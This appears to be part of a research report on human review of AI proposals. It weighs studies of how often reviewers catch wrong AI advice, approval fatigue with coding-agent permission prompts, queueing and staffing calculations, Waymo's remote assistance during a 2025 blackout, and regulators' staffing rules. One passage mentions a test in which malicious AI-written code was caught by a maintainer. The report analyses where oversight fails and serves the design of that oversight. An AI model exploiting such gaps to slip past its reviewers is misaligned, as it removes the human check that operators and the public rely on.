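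The 39% figure should not be used directly in a staffing plan. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different choice of defects would have produced a different average. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and a professional operator with a crew working on the line would presumably take more care. On the other hand, a third of the tasks had a silent defect, so errors were much more common in the study than in the control room. The paper gives no false rejection rate, so readers cannot calculate the reviewers' sensitivity. If the operator detected 39% of wrong proposals, about 1.5 would pass per shift, twice as many as in the example.

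### Approval rates for permission prompts

Coding agents also provide data from everyday use. Many of them ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, much as an AI under prior approval would ask an operator. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these prompts. The company presented this as a sign of approval fatigue.

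Fatigue is plausible, but as with switching proposals, the approval rate alone can't prove it. Suppose users should refuse 5% of prompts. A careful user who refuses 70% of those, and just under 4% of the harmless ones, approves 93% overall. A user who refuses 7% of prompts at random has the same approval rate but stops only 7% of the bad actions.

The prompts differ from switching proposals in that the user has usually just asked for the work and expects the command that follows, so approving it quickly may be reasonable. Many mistakes in code are also reversible. An operator who approved 93% of switching actions within two seconds would be more worrying, though mainly because of the speed rather than the approval rate.

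Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to shift from approving actions in advance towards monitoring the agent, and not simply to stop paying attention. These figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

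Human review has also stopped malicious code in at least one documented case. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, the code was rejected by a human maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter a software project. One rejection shows that a maintainer can catch harmful code, but it is not enough to estimate how often maintainers do. A maintainer can also usually refuse a change without disrupting the project, whereas a grid operator who refuses a switching action may leave a line overloaded.

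### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments have given trained professionals deliberately wrong advice, which makes these experiments a closer match for operators' work in one respect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, into two groups. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received advice with no planted errors, and the other received wrong advice in three cases.

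The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because both groups had AI advice, the comparison isolates the effect of the errors from that of using AI. If the whole loss came from the three cases with wrong advice, accuracy on those cases dropped by about 28 points.

That is a serious loss, though it means the physicians did not just copy the advice. They could work out a diagnosis from the case itself, as an operator can run her own power-flow calculation. The trial doesn't give a false rejection rate in the sense that matters for a control room, and its written cases leave out the interruptions of a hospital ward.

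An earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), separated the results for right and wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the ten practice images, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
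|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only with correct suggestions would have seen little difference between novices and experts. Similarly, the experienced air traffic controllers' 95% acceptance rate came from a test without unsafe advice, so it doesn't show whether they would have rejected such advice.

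The right-hand column may understate how often radiologists caught the AI's errors, because a radiologist who rejected the suggested category but chose another wrong one would be counted as incorrect. Images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder, and the study had no readings without AI for comparison. Even so, the fall from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers is hard to explain unless the advice influenced them. The trial by Qazi and colleagues two years later provides similar evidence for language models, and its control group removes some of these doubts.

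### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a screener uses a computer-generated risk score to help decide whether the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the ones they should have seen.

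The screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had warned them of the fault, but they had spoken to the caller or read the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they had a basis for judging the risk themselves.

The study covered real work over a long period rather than a laboratory test, which makes it some of the best evidence in favour of human review. It does not give a detection rate, because many of the wrong scores differed from the right ones only in degree, and the "right" score was itself only an estimate of risk. A screener may also have disagreed with the tool for reasons unrelated to the fault. With a switching action, one can at least check afterwards whether the line was under repair.

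### What the average of many experiments means

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

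This result does not prove that human review makes AI worse, although people sometimes cite it as proof. This is partly because "the better of the two" is a demanding standard, and a company may not know in advance which one is better. The experiments also predate most coding agents, and many of them measured ordinary accuracy, which counts every mistake equally.

In the control room example, 1% of decisions are mistaken without review. With the reviewer, about 5% are, and almost all of those are needless refusals. Judged by accuracy alone, she makes the system worse, even though she stops 70% of the wrong actions. Leaving aside the cost of her time, the review is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless refusal.

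Even so, the meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that adding a person automatically improves decisions.

### Where reviewers succeeded and failed

| Evidence | Design | Detection result | Distance from infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | 47 people in a simulated chemical plant, about half with AI; advice treated as optimal | Not measured | Close setting; short sessions |
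| Westin and colleagues, 2013 | 16 controllers; some advice copied their own solutions | Not measured; they rejected 25% of their own solutions | Close: professionals in a simulator |
| Westin and colleagues, 2015 | 5 experienced controllers and 9 trainees; all advice safe | Not measured; they rejected 5% and 28% | Close, but very small |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers; silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% resolved; false rejections not reported | Far: short tasks, low stakes |
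| Anthropic | Everyday permission prompts | Unknown; users approved 93% | Similar approval step, different work |
| UK AI Security Institute | One maintainer reviewing code | Malicious code rejected; no rate | Far: refusal costs little |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians; wrong advice in half of one group's cases | Accuracy 73%, against 85% without planted errors | Professionals, but written cases |
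| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists; 30% of main-test suggestions wrong | 20% to 46% correct when the suggestion was wrong | Professionals, but image reading |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare screeners shown some wrong scores | More overrides of wrong scores; no simple rate | Real work, but judgements about people |

The studies that most closely resemble control-room work provide the least evidence on whether reviewers detect errors, partly for practical reasons. Professional operators are scarce, and the 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden were available for only about three hours at a time. Researchers would need many shifts to observe enough cases of how controllers handle an error that occurs once in 100 proposals.

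Reviewers' access to separate evidence seems to explain much of the difference between good and bad results. The child-welfare screeners had the caller's account, which didn't come from the scoring tool. The programmers who found silent defects mostly created their own evidence by testing a requirement the supplied checks left out. Those who missed the defects often repeated a check the agent's code had already passed.

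But reviewers can miss errors even when they have separate evidence. The radiologists had the X-ray in front of them and still often agreed with a wrong suggestion, perhaps because an image can support more than one reading and the suggestion influences which one they choose. Experience helped the radiologists, as it did the programmers. A switching error that shows up as an impossible power flow is more like the unpaid refund, where the right test gives a result that is hard to dispute.

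People also did better when they had a reason to expect an error. The programmers improved after seeing their failures. The air traffic controllers knew that every suggestion would work, and the experienced ones accepted nearly all of them. An operator using a good AI in normal service is closer to the controllers' situation, although she has no guarantee that the advice is safe.

A single detection rate for the example control room therefore would not show the large differences between errors. The operator calculates the power flows, so she may catch most proposals that would overload a line, a much higher share than the programmers' 39%. But the crew's permit for line 7 is in another system, so she could spend the full four minutes checking the proposal to energise that line and still miss the error, like the programmer who reran the supplied example.

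## How much review one person can do

In the example control room, the proposals that arrive each hour take 80 minutes to review, which is more than any one operator can do properly. The number of reviewers needed depends on how often proposals arrive, how long each review takes and how busy a reviewer can be before her work suffers.

### From proposals to people

The average number of reviewers busy at any moment is

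reviewers busy = proposals per hour × hours per review.

For the control room that gives 20 × 4/60, or 1.33. Nobody can review proposals for every minute of a shift, because she also takes calls, writes logs and needs to rest. Planners therefore set a ceiling on utilisation, the share of a reviewer's time on duty that review work takes up, and divide by it:

reviewers on duty = reviewers busy ÷ utilisation ceiling.

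If each reviewer can spend at most 70% of her time on reviews, the control room needs 1.33 ÷ 0.7 = 1.9 reviewers, which rounds up to two. Each of them then spends 67% of her time on reviews.

Small changes in the inputs can add a reviewer. If a review takes five minutes instead of four, the formula gives 2.4, so the room needs three reviewers instead of two. Lowering the ceiling to 60% also raises the number to three. A company that has never timed its reviews can't know whether it needs two reviewers or three.

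A single reviewer could finish 15 proposals an hour, and the backlog would grow by five an hour, to 60 by the end of a 12-hour shift. More likely, she would speed up. To keep pace, she would have to cut each review to three minutes and do nothing else. If she spent only 70% of her time reviewing, she would have just over two minutes for each proposal. In Lijo's model, where the chance of finding an error rises with search time, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors in four minutes catches about 60% in three minutes and less than half in two, and the length of the queue would not reveal the drop.

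### Too busy and not busy enough

The best-known evidence for a 70% ceiling on how much of the time an operator can be busy comes from a military simulation. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to new targets. With 16 missiles, performance and situation awareness dropped significantly. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines once operators are busy 70% of the time. The capacity model of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, also treats a controller as overloaded at about 70%, or 42 minutes of measured work per hour.

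Neither figure comes from people checking AI proposals. The missile experiment compared only three workloads, so it can't show whether trouble starts at 60%, 70% or 80%. Utilisation also measures time, not difficulty. An operator probably tires less from 40 minutes of routine outage checks than from 40 minutes of switching near repair crews. For the control room, 70% is a sensible first guess that the company should replace with its own measurements.

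Reviewers can also have too little to do. In a 2013 study of boredom, Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with a task only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. But four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, and one of them did well by switching his attention back to the screen at intervals.

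That makes it hard to set a lower limit on utilisation. A company that kept six reviewers on duty all year in case of a storm would give each of them one proposal every 18 minutes in normal conditions, a rate within the range of the boredom experiment. Reviewers could do other control-room work between proposals, as long as they can drop it quickly.

### How long proposals wait

Two reviewers have enough time on average, but proposals don't arrive at even intervals. Sometimes three come within a minute, and the third has to wait. In 1917 the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published the mathematics of such queues for telephone exchanges. His formula for cases where callers wait is now called Erlang C.

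Let c be the number of reviewers, a the average number busy (1.33 here) and S the average review time. The formula combines two quantities:

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

B = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a)

share of proposals that wait = B/(A + B)

average wait = share that wait × S/(c − a)

With two reviewers, A is 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 and B is 0.889 × 3 = 2.67, so 2.67/5, or 53%, of proposals wait. The average wait for all proposals, including those that don't wait, is 0.533 × 4/0.667 = 3.2 minutes. About one proposal in ten waits longer than ten minutes, which could be too long for an overloaded line.

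The formula assumes that proposals arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that any reviewer can take any proposal in order of arrival. It also assumes that no proposal expires and that conditions stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average wait would be roughly half as long. The wait would be longer if proposals came in bursts, as they do on a power grid, where one failed line can overload several others. Interruptions such as phone calls also lengthen the wait.

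Even reviewers who never tired would need spare time to keep the queue short, which is another reason to cap utilisation. With two reviewers, the formula gives an average wait of about 7 minutes at 80% utilisation, 17 minutes at 90% and 37 minutes at 95%.

Suppose a storm triples the rate to 60 proposals an hour:

| Reviewers on duty | Normal conditions: 20 proposals an hour | Storm: 60 proposals an hour |
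|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backlog grows by 5 an hour | Backlog grows by 45 an hour |
| 2 | 53% wait; average 3.2 minutes | Backlog grows by 30 an hour |
| 3 | 18% wait; average 0.4 minutes | Backlog grows by 15 an hour |
| 4 | 5% wait; average 0.1 minutes | No spare time, so the queue never settles |
| 5 | Almost none wait | 55% wait; average 2.2 minutes |
| 6 | Almost none wait | 28% wait; average 0.6 minutes |

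With two reviewers, a three-hour storm leaves a backlog of 90 proposals. If they review them in order, the last one waits three hours, and by then the grid has changed. After the storm, they can finish only ten more proposals an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another nine hours. In practice, they would discard most of the old proposals.

They could instead keep up by spending two minutes on each proposal and taking no breaks. By Lijo's formula, they would then catch about 45% of errors instead of 70%. There would also be three times as many errors to catch, even if the AI is just as reliable in bad weather. As a result, they would approve more than five times as many wrong actions per hour as in normal conditions.

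Calling in help works if it arrives soon. If four extra reviewers start an hour into the storm, they find a backlog of 30 proposals. All six reviewers together can finish 90 proposals an hour while 60 arrive, so they clear the backlog in an hour.

Six reviewers in the storm are as busy as two in normal conditions, at 67%, but the average wait is less than a fifth as long because someone in a larger group is more likely to be free when a proposal arrives. A grid company with several control rooms could therefore shorten waits by sharing one pool of reviewers. This helps only if a reviewer in one region knows the lines in another well enough to reject a bad proposal there.

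### Filling a post day and night

The formulas give the number of people on duty at one time. A post staffed around the clock takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. An employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 hours, but if leave takes 200, training 80 and sickness 50, she is available for 1,750. Dividing 8,760 by 1,750 gives about five employees per post.

Interiano writes in his reply for Aurora that its remote assistance specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four-day and three-day weeks. That averages 42 hours a week, so four people can cover one position for all 168 hours of the week only if nobody is ill or on holiday, and a fifth is needed to cover absences.

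Aurora's specialists must leave their workstations during breaks, so someone else has to cover or the queue grows. If each reviewer takes an hour of breaks in a 12-hour shift, each post needs about five and a half employees instead of five.

The control room therefore needs about ten employees to staff its two posts around the clock, before allowing for breaks. Three posts would need 15 employees, and six would need 30. The six positions that California's emergency office requested under SB 833 would staff just over one such post, even if all six people did nothing but review.

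### Alarm limits and fan-out

Process plants have had rules of thumb for operator workload for decades, but these are based on the number of alarms. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, was first published in 1999. Its background included the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. The guide rates an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, one every two minutes as probably too demanding, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable.

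ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, gives similar figures. About six alarms an hour per operator is likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. Under the standard, more than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and floods should occupy less than 1% of the time.

If proposals were alarms, 20 an hour would be too many for one operator, but two operators could manage ten an hour each. The workload formula gives the same result, but partly by coincidence, because its result depends on how long each alarm takes. At four minutes each, six alarms an hour would take up 40% of an operator's time and 12 would take up 80%. At one minute each, 12 would take up only 20%.

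Responding to an alarm is a different task from approving a proposal. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, and she has to work out what to do. A proposal includes an answer, which may save her time but also makes it easier to accept that answer without looking for another. If nobody responds to an alarm, the plant keeps running and the problem may get worse, whereas a proposal that needs prior approval isn't carried out until someone reviews it. The alarm limits also reflect how many alarms operators can cope with, not how many wrong recommendations they would notice at that rate.

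Robotics researchers approached the question from the other side, asking how many machines one person can supervise. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this number the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore its performance. If a robot works alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, one person can supervise ten such robots.

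That is an upper limit, because it assumes the robots take turns and the person never rests. With a 70% ceiling, the limit falls from ten robots to seven. Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time robots spend waiting for help, including the time before their supervisor notices something is wrong. In their 2008 simulation of unmanned aircraft, this cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%.

Prior approval removes most of the neglect time, since the AI can't act until a person has responded. The control room's AI makes a proposal every three minutes, and each needs four minutes of attention, so the fan-out is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, meaning one reviewer can supervise three quarters of one AI. This is the reciprocal of the workload (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33), and it shows how much of the saving from automation an approval rule can use up.

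### Waymo's 70 assistants

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. This ratio is only partly comparable to a control room's, because the assistants respond to requests from the cars and don't approve every action.

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, published with Interiano's, says the company tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to decide how many assistants it needs. Requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. Waymo withheld the request rate and the operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, although the ratio for the whole fleet can be calculated from two numbers in the same letter. The number of cars on the road at a given hour is unknown.

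The published figures put an upper limit on how much help Waymo's cars can be getting. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Divided among 400,000 weekly trips, that is 106 seconds per trip, or 74 seconds if they are busy 70% of the time. The true average must be lower, because some of the 70 belong to a team that deals with collisions, police and towing. Over four million miles a week, the assistants' entire working time comes to less than 11 seconds a mile, so they could not approve each turn and lane change.

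#### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, which is close to requiring prior approval for that decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution early in its deployment.

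According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission, lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its ride service and sped up parking its cars or sending them back to their depots.

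Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some were due to ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, so the total is not a count of cars stuck waiting for approval. A summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA) of a later city hearing refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be a count of stops, not vehicles.

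The delays affected more than the cars' passengers. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow replies to its cars.

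The average workload would not have predicted this. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had needed a 30-second confirmation, a high estimate for a task that usually takes "a matter of seconds", the total would be about 58 hours of work. If about 70 assistants were on duty then too, they had about 420 working hours between noon and 6 pm, so the confirmations would have taken up only 14% of their time.

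The backlog most likely formed because the requests arrived close together, on top of the assistants' normal work for the rest of the fleet. Assistants may also have needed longer than usual to judge an intersection in the dark, and some may not have been certified for that type of request. The Erlang C staffing formula would not have shown this risk, because it assumes that requests are independent, and here one burnt-out substation had caused hundreds of cars to send the same request.

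The risk of waiting for human approval depends as much on the state the system is left in as on how long it waits. While a switching proposal awaits approval, the grid stays as it was, which may or may not be safe. A self-driving car that waits in an intersection can block a fire engine behind it.

#### Fewer questions instead of more people

At a March 2026 hearing he had called, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said Waymo needed more staff and a way to expand to "a much larger workforce in emergencies". Waymo mainly reduced the number of requests its cars make for remote assistance instead. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights without power. Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases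 in these requests so that it can act sooner.

This is an effective fix for queueing because it removes the requests most likely to arrive together, which no realistic number of extra staff could do as cheaply. It also removes the human check in the conditions Waymo designed it for. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often assistants had answered that it was not safe to go, which Waymo has not published. If they almost never did, the confirmations caused delay and added very little protection.

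A fix for power cuts doesn't cover other kinds of regional emergency. Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), though it isn't clear whether a backlog of requests played any part. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. The equivalent for a grid operator would be to test the approval queue against the worst storm on record.

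Zoox, a competitor, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves sessions to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. A control room could copy the last option by having its AI propose fewer actions when the queue gets long, but someone would still have to deal with the overloaded lines.

#### A wrong answer about a school bus

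In the Austin incident of January 2026, an assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that the school bus had no active signals. NTSB also reports that a month earlier, Waymo had notified the US road safety regulator of a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then, Austin's schools had reported several cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses.

Nobody has shown that workload caused the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include how long the assistant took or how many requests were waiting. In a letter written five weeks after the incident, Waymo declined to describe events in which remote assistance had played a part, citing confidentiality. The company said it measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time. Most employers with a queue would do the same, but assistants under pressure to answer quickly may look less carefully, and Waymo didn't explain how it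 balances speed against correctness.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, not just giving advice, even if the software remains in charge. The same could be said of the answer about the bus in this incident. If a car will act on a reply, whoever sets staffing for the queue should give assistants enough time to make a real decision.

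#### What the senator's office found

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and all of them refused to say how often their assistants intervene. Without that number, an outsider can't calculate the workload or judge whether 70 people are enough.

Waymo was the only company to use overseas staff, with about half of its assistants in the Philippines. It was also the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US driving licence. It requires those assistants to hold a Philippine licence and trains them on local road rules. One question in the report is whether the assistant in the school-bus incident had a US licence. The NTSB places that assistant in Michigan, so overseas staffing is unlikely to explain the incident.

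The fourth finding, that transmission delays vary between companies, probably gets too much attention. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Waymo's median delay to its overseas centres is 250 milliseconds. During the blackout, cars stood still for two minutes or more, at least 480 times as long, and a faster network would not have shortened the queue.

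The fifth finding casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, which also affects staffing. A company could let its assistants work fast if the software reliably caught their mistakes. Otherwise, they need more time for each answer, and the company needs more of them for the same number of cars.

Waymo's planned growth will test its ratio of cars to assistants. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026 and would grow fivefold in 14 months. At 43 cars per assistant, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty, or some 2,300 employees at five per post. To keep to the 70 it had on duty in February, Waymo would have to cut the help each car needs by 85%. The company expects that need to keep falling, but even a fleet that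 rarely needs help on an ordinary day could send thousands of requests at once during a power outage.

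## How regulators set staffing levels

Waymo decides how many remote assistants to put on duty. Companies that run reactors, railways, pipelines or power grids have less freedom, because their regulators decide how many people a job needs, or at least how a company should work it out. Regulators have used five main methods: a fixed minimum, a ratio of people to machines, an analysis of the work followed by a simulator test, a duty to measure workload, and a qualification requirement that doesn't specify a number of staff. None of them comes from a rule about approving AI proposals, so each needs some adapting to fit the example control room.

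### Fixed minimums

In July 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift at a nuclear power plant. Under the rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m) in the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, a plant with one running reactor needs to have on site two senior operators, who can direct others, and two operators. A plant with two running reactors that share a control room needs two senior operators and three operators. Every fuelled reactor must also have a licensed person at its controls at all times.

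Compliance is easy to show because an inspector can compare the shift roster with the table and check the licences. According to the NRC's *Task HF1*, the agency had planned to derive the minimum crew from workload models, task analyses and risk data. But the numbers in the table depend only on how many reactors and control rooms a site has and how many reactors are running.

The weakness of this method became clear within a decade. NRC's *Issue 175* describes how some plants also gave their operators firefighting and security duties, so a crew that met the minimum could be short of people in an emergency. Some plants also gave a second job to the shift technical advisor, the engineer who helps the crew understand an accident. The advisor might have to lead the fire brigade while the crew needed engineering advice.

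An industry survey covered 110 of 113 licensees, and all 110 said their staffing was adequate when they compared it with two recent incidents. Brookhaven National Laboratory later visited seven plants for an NRC study and found that none had used a systematic process to set its staffing, although such methods existed. Each plant required only the legal minimum number of licensed operators. Actual crews were usually larger, but the companies were trying to cut costs, and their licences would have allowed them to reduce crews to the minimum. The NRC published the findings and closed the issue in 1996 without new requirements, because its staff saw too little basis for a general rule.

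In April 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) set a fixed minimum of two crew members for most US trains. To start a one-person service, a railroad had to submit a risk assessment and obtain special approval. The rule made exceptions for some existing one-person services.

FRA has had trouble supporting its two-person crew requirement with evidence. It first proposed the requirement in 2016, three years after a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster, and FRA conceded that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019, but a federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021. FRA issued the rule in 2024, and railroads soon challenged it in court.

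### Ratios of people to machines

China's transport ministry set a staffing ratio for driverless taxis in its December 2023 trial guidelines. If the city government agrees, a fully autonomous taxi may carry passengers without a safety officer on board, but the company must have at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. An inspector can check compliance by counting only the remote officers on duty and the vehicles in service.

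If all of Waymo's 3,000 cars were on the road, the Chinese ratio would require 1,000 assistants on duty instead of about 70. Such a strict ratio is expensive and seems wasteful on an ordinary day, but it keeps waits short when many cars need help at once. If every car requested help at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car in a group of three would wait one minute for an assistant. In a group of 43, which is Waymo's ratio, the last car would wait 21 minutes.

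The ratio does not adjust when the machines need more or less help. The company must employ the same number of people even if new software needs help half as often, and it need not add any if a faulty update doubles the number of requests.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving regulates the remote supervisor's duties but sets no fixed number of vehicles per supervisor, so the operating company has to decide how many one person can handle. In the exceptional case where a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must propose an alternative manoeuvre and wait for a human "technical supervisor" to approve it.

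The US Federal Aviation Administration forbids a remote pilot to operate more than one small drone at a time (14 CFR 107.35), but a company can apply for a waiver if it shows that it can fly safely. Under such waivers, one pilot can be in charge of the hundreds of drones in a light show. That seems reasonable because the safe ratio depends on what the pilot has to do, and in a light show software flies the planned routes while the pilot mainly decides whether to stop the show.

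### Task analysis and simulator tests

A more demanding method, described in NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing human factors in plant design, bases staffing on the work to be done. The designer lists the functions that keep the plant safe and assigns each one to people or machines. The designer then breaks the human functions into tasks and works out how many people, with what skills, are needed to do them in the time available. Displays, procedures and training come next, and finally real crews test the finished design in a simulator.

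A company can use such an analysis to request an exemption from the fixed table. *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator* (NUREG-1791; Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) sets out how NRC staff should judge the request.

The best-known case is NuScale, a US company that designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and a single control room. The control room would have needed at least 13 people to have a licensed person at the controls of each reactor and a senior operator in charge. NuScale first proposed six licensed operators and later three, and the NRC accepted the three-person crew in 2021. The reactors are designed to shut down and cool themselves without operator action, and NuScale tested its crews in simulated events that affected several reactors. The NRC also let NuScale drop the shift technical advisor, and it acknowledged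 this precedent in its response to comments on newer rules (NRC, 2026).

This evidence is better than a roster, but it comes from simulators. NuScale's first planned US plant was cancelled in 2023, so the three-person crew has no record of real operation. A simulator test covers only the scenarios chosen for it, and the crew knows that something is about to go wrong. People find more errors when they expect them, as the programmers who learned of their own mistakes showed.

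#### The British assessment, step by step

In 2001 the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a method, developed by the consultancy Entec, for assessing control-room staffing at chemical plants (CRR 348/2001). Companies were reducing their control-room staff at the time, and HSE wanted a way to tell when they had cut too many. The method doesn't require a simulator.

The company first describes its present staffing and any change it plans. It then chooses scenarios, including the worst emergencies and smaller upsets that could grow into one. For each scenario, a team that includes operators works through yes-or-no questions about whether the people on shift could detect the problem, diagnose it and recover in time. Six principles underlie the questions, and all of them make sense in a grid control room:

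| Principle | Test for the AI reviewers |
|---|---|
| Skilled staff supervise the process continuously | Is a qualified reviewer at the desk during breaks and shift changes? |
| Distractions do not cause staff to miss alarms | Does somebody else take routine calls from substations? |
| Staff can get correct, intelligible information for diagnosis and recovery | Can the reviewer see the repair crews' permits? |
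| Communication links are reliable | Can she reach a crew if the main telephone system fails? |
| Helpers can arrive in time | Do extra reviewers start work before the backlog becomes dangerous? |
| Operating staff can concentrate on making the plant safe | Does someone else brief managers and the press during a storm? |

A single "no" means the arrangement fails for that scenario. The company then rates itself on a series of "ladders", scales that run from poor practice to best practice and mark a minimum acceptable level. They cover matters such as fatigue, training, and whether operators are willing to start an emergency recovery even if it stops production. Finally, the company plans how to correct the failures and repeats the assessment for the new arrangement.

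HSE's method can reveal problems that more staff would not solve. In the line 7 example, the permit is in a separate system, so the control room fails the assessment on information no matter how many reviewers it has. The method does not tell a manager how many people to put on the roster.

The company carries out the assessment itself, and a manager who wants to remove a post has a reason to choose mild scenarios.

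### A duty to measure workload

US pipeline companies must review the amount and type of activity that each controller in the control room handles at least once a calendar year, with no more than 15 months between reviews. The aim is to ensure that controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and respond to them. The requirement is in 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 49 CFR 195.446 for hazardous liquids such as oil.

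A company shows compliance by giving inspectors its written procedures and workload records. It must also manage fatigue, check that its displays match the equipment in the field, and involve control-room staff when it plans significant changes to the pipeline. These duties address the conditions for meaningful review more directly than a staffing roster does.

The rules set no maximum workload. One company could set its limit at 40 minutes of alarm work an hour and another at 55, and an inspector would have no official figure to judge either against. An annual review may also miss a busy week. If quiet nights keep the average low, the company may never notice that its controllers cannot cope with a winter storm.

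Controllers can misinterpret an alarm even when they have enough time to look at it. In July 2010, before companies had to comply with the new rules, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Control-room staff misread the alarms for more than 17 hours and restarted the pumps twice, because they all attributed the low pressure to the same harmless cause.

### Qualifications in place of numbers

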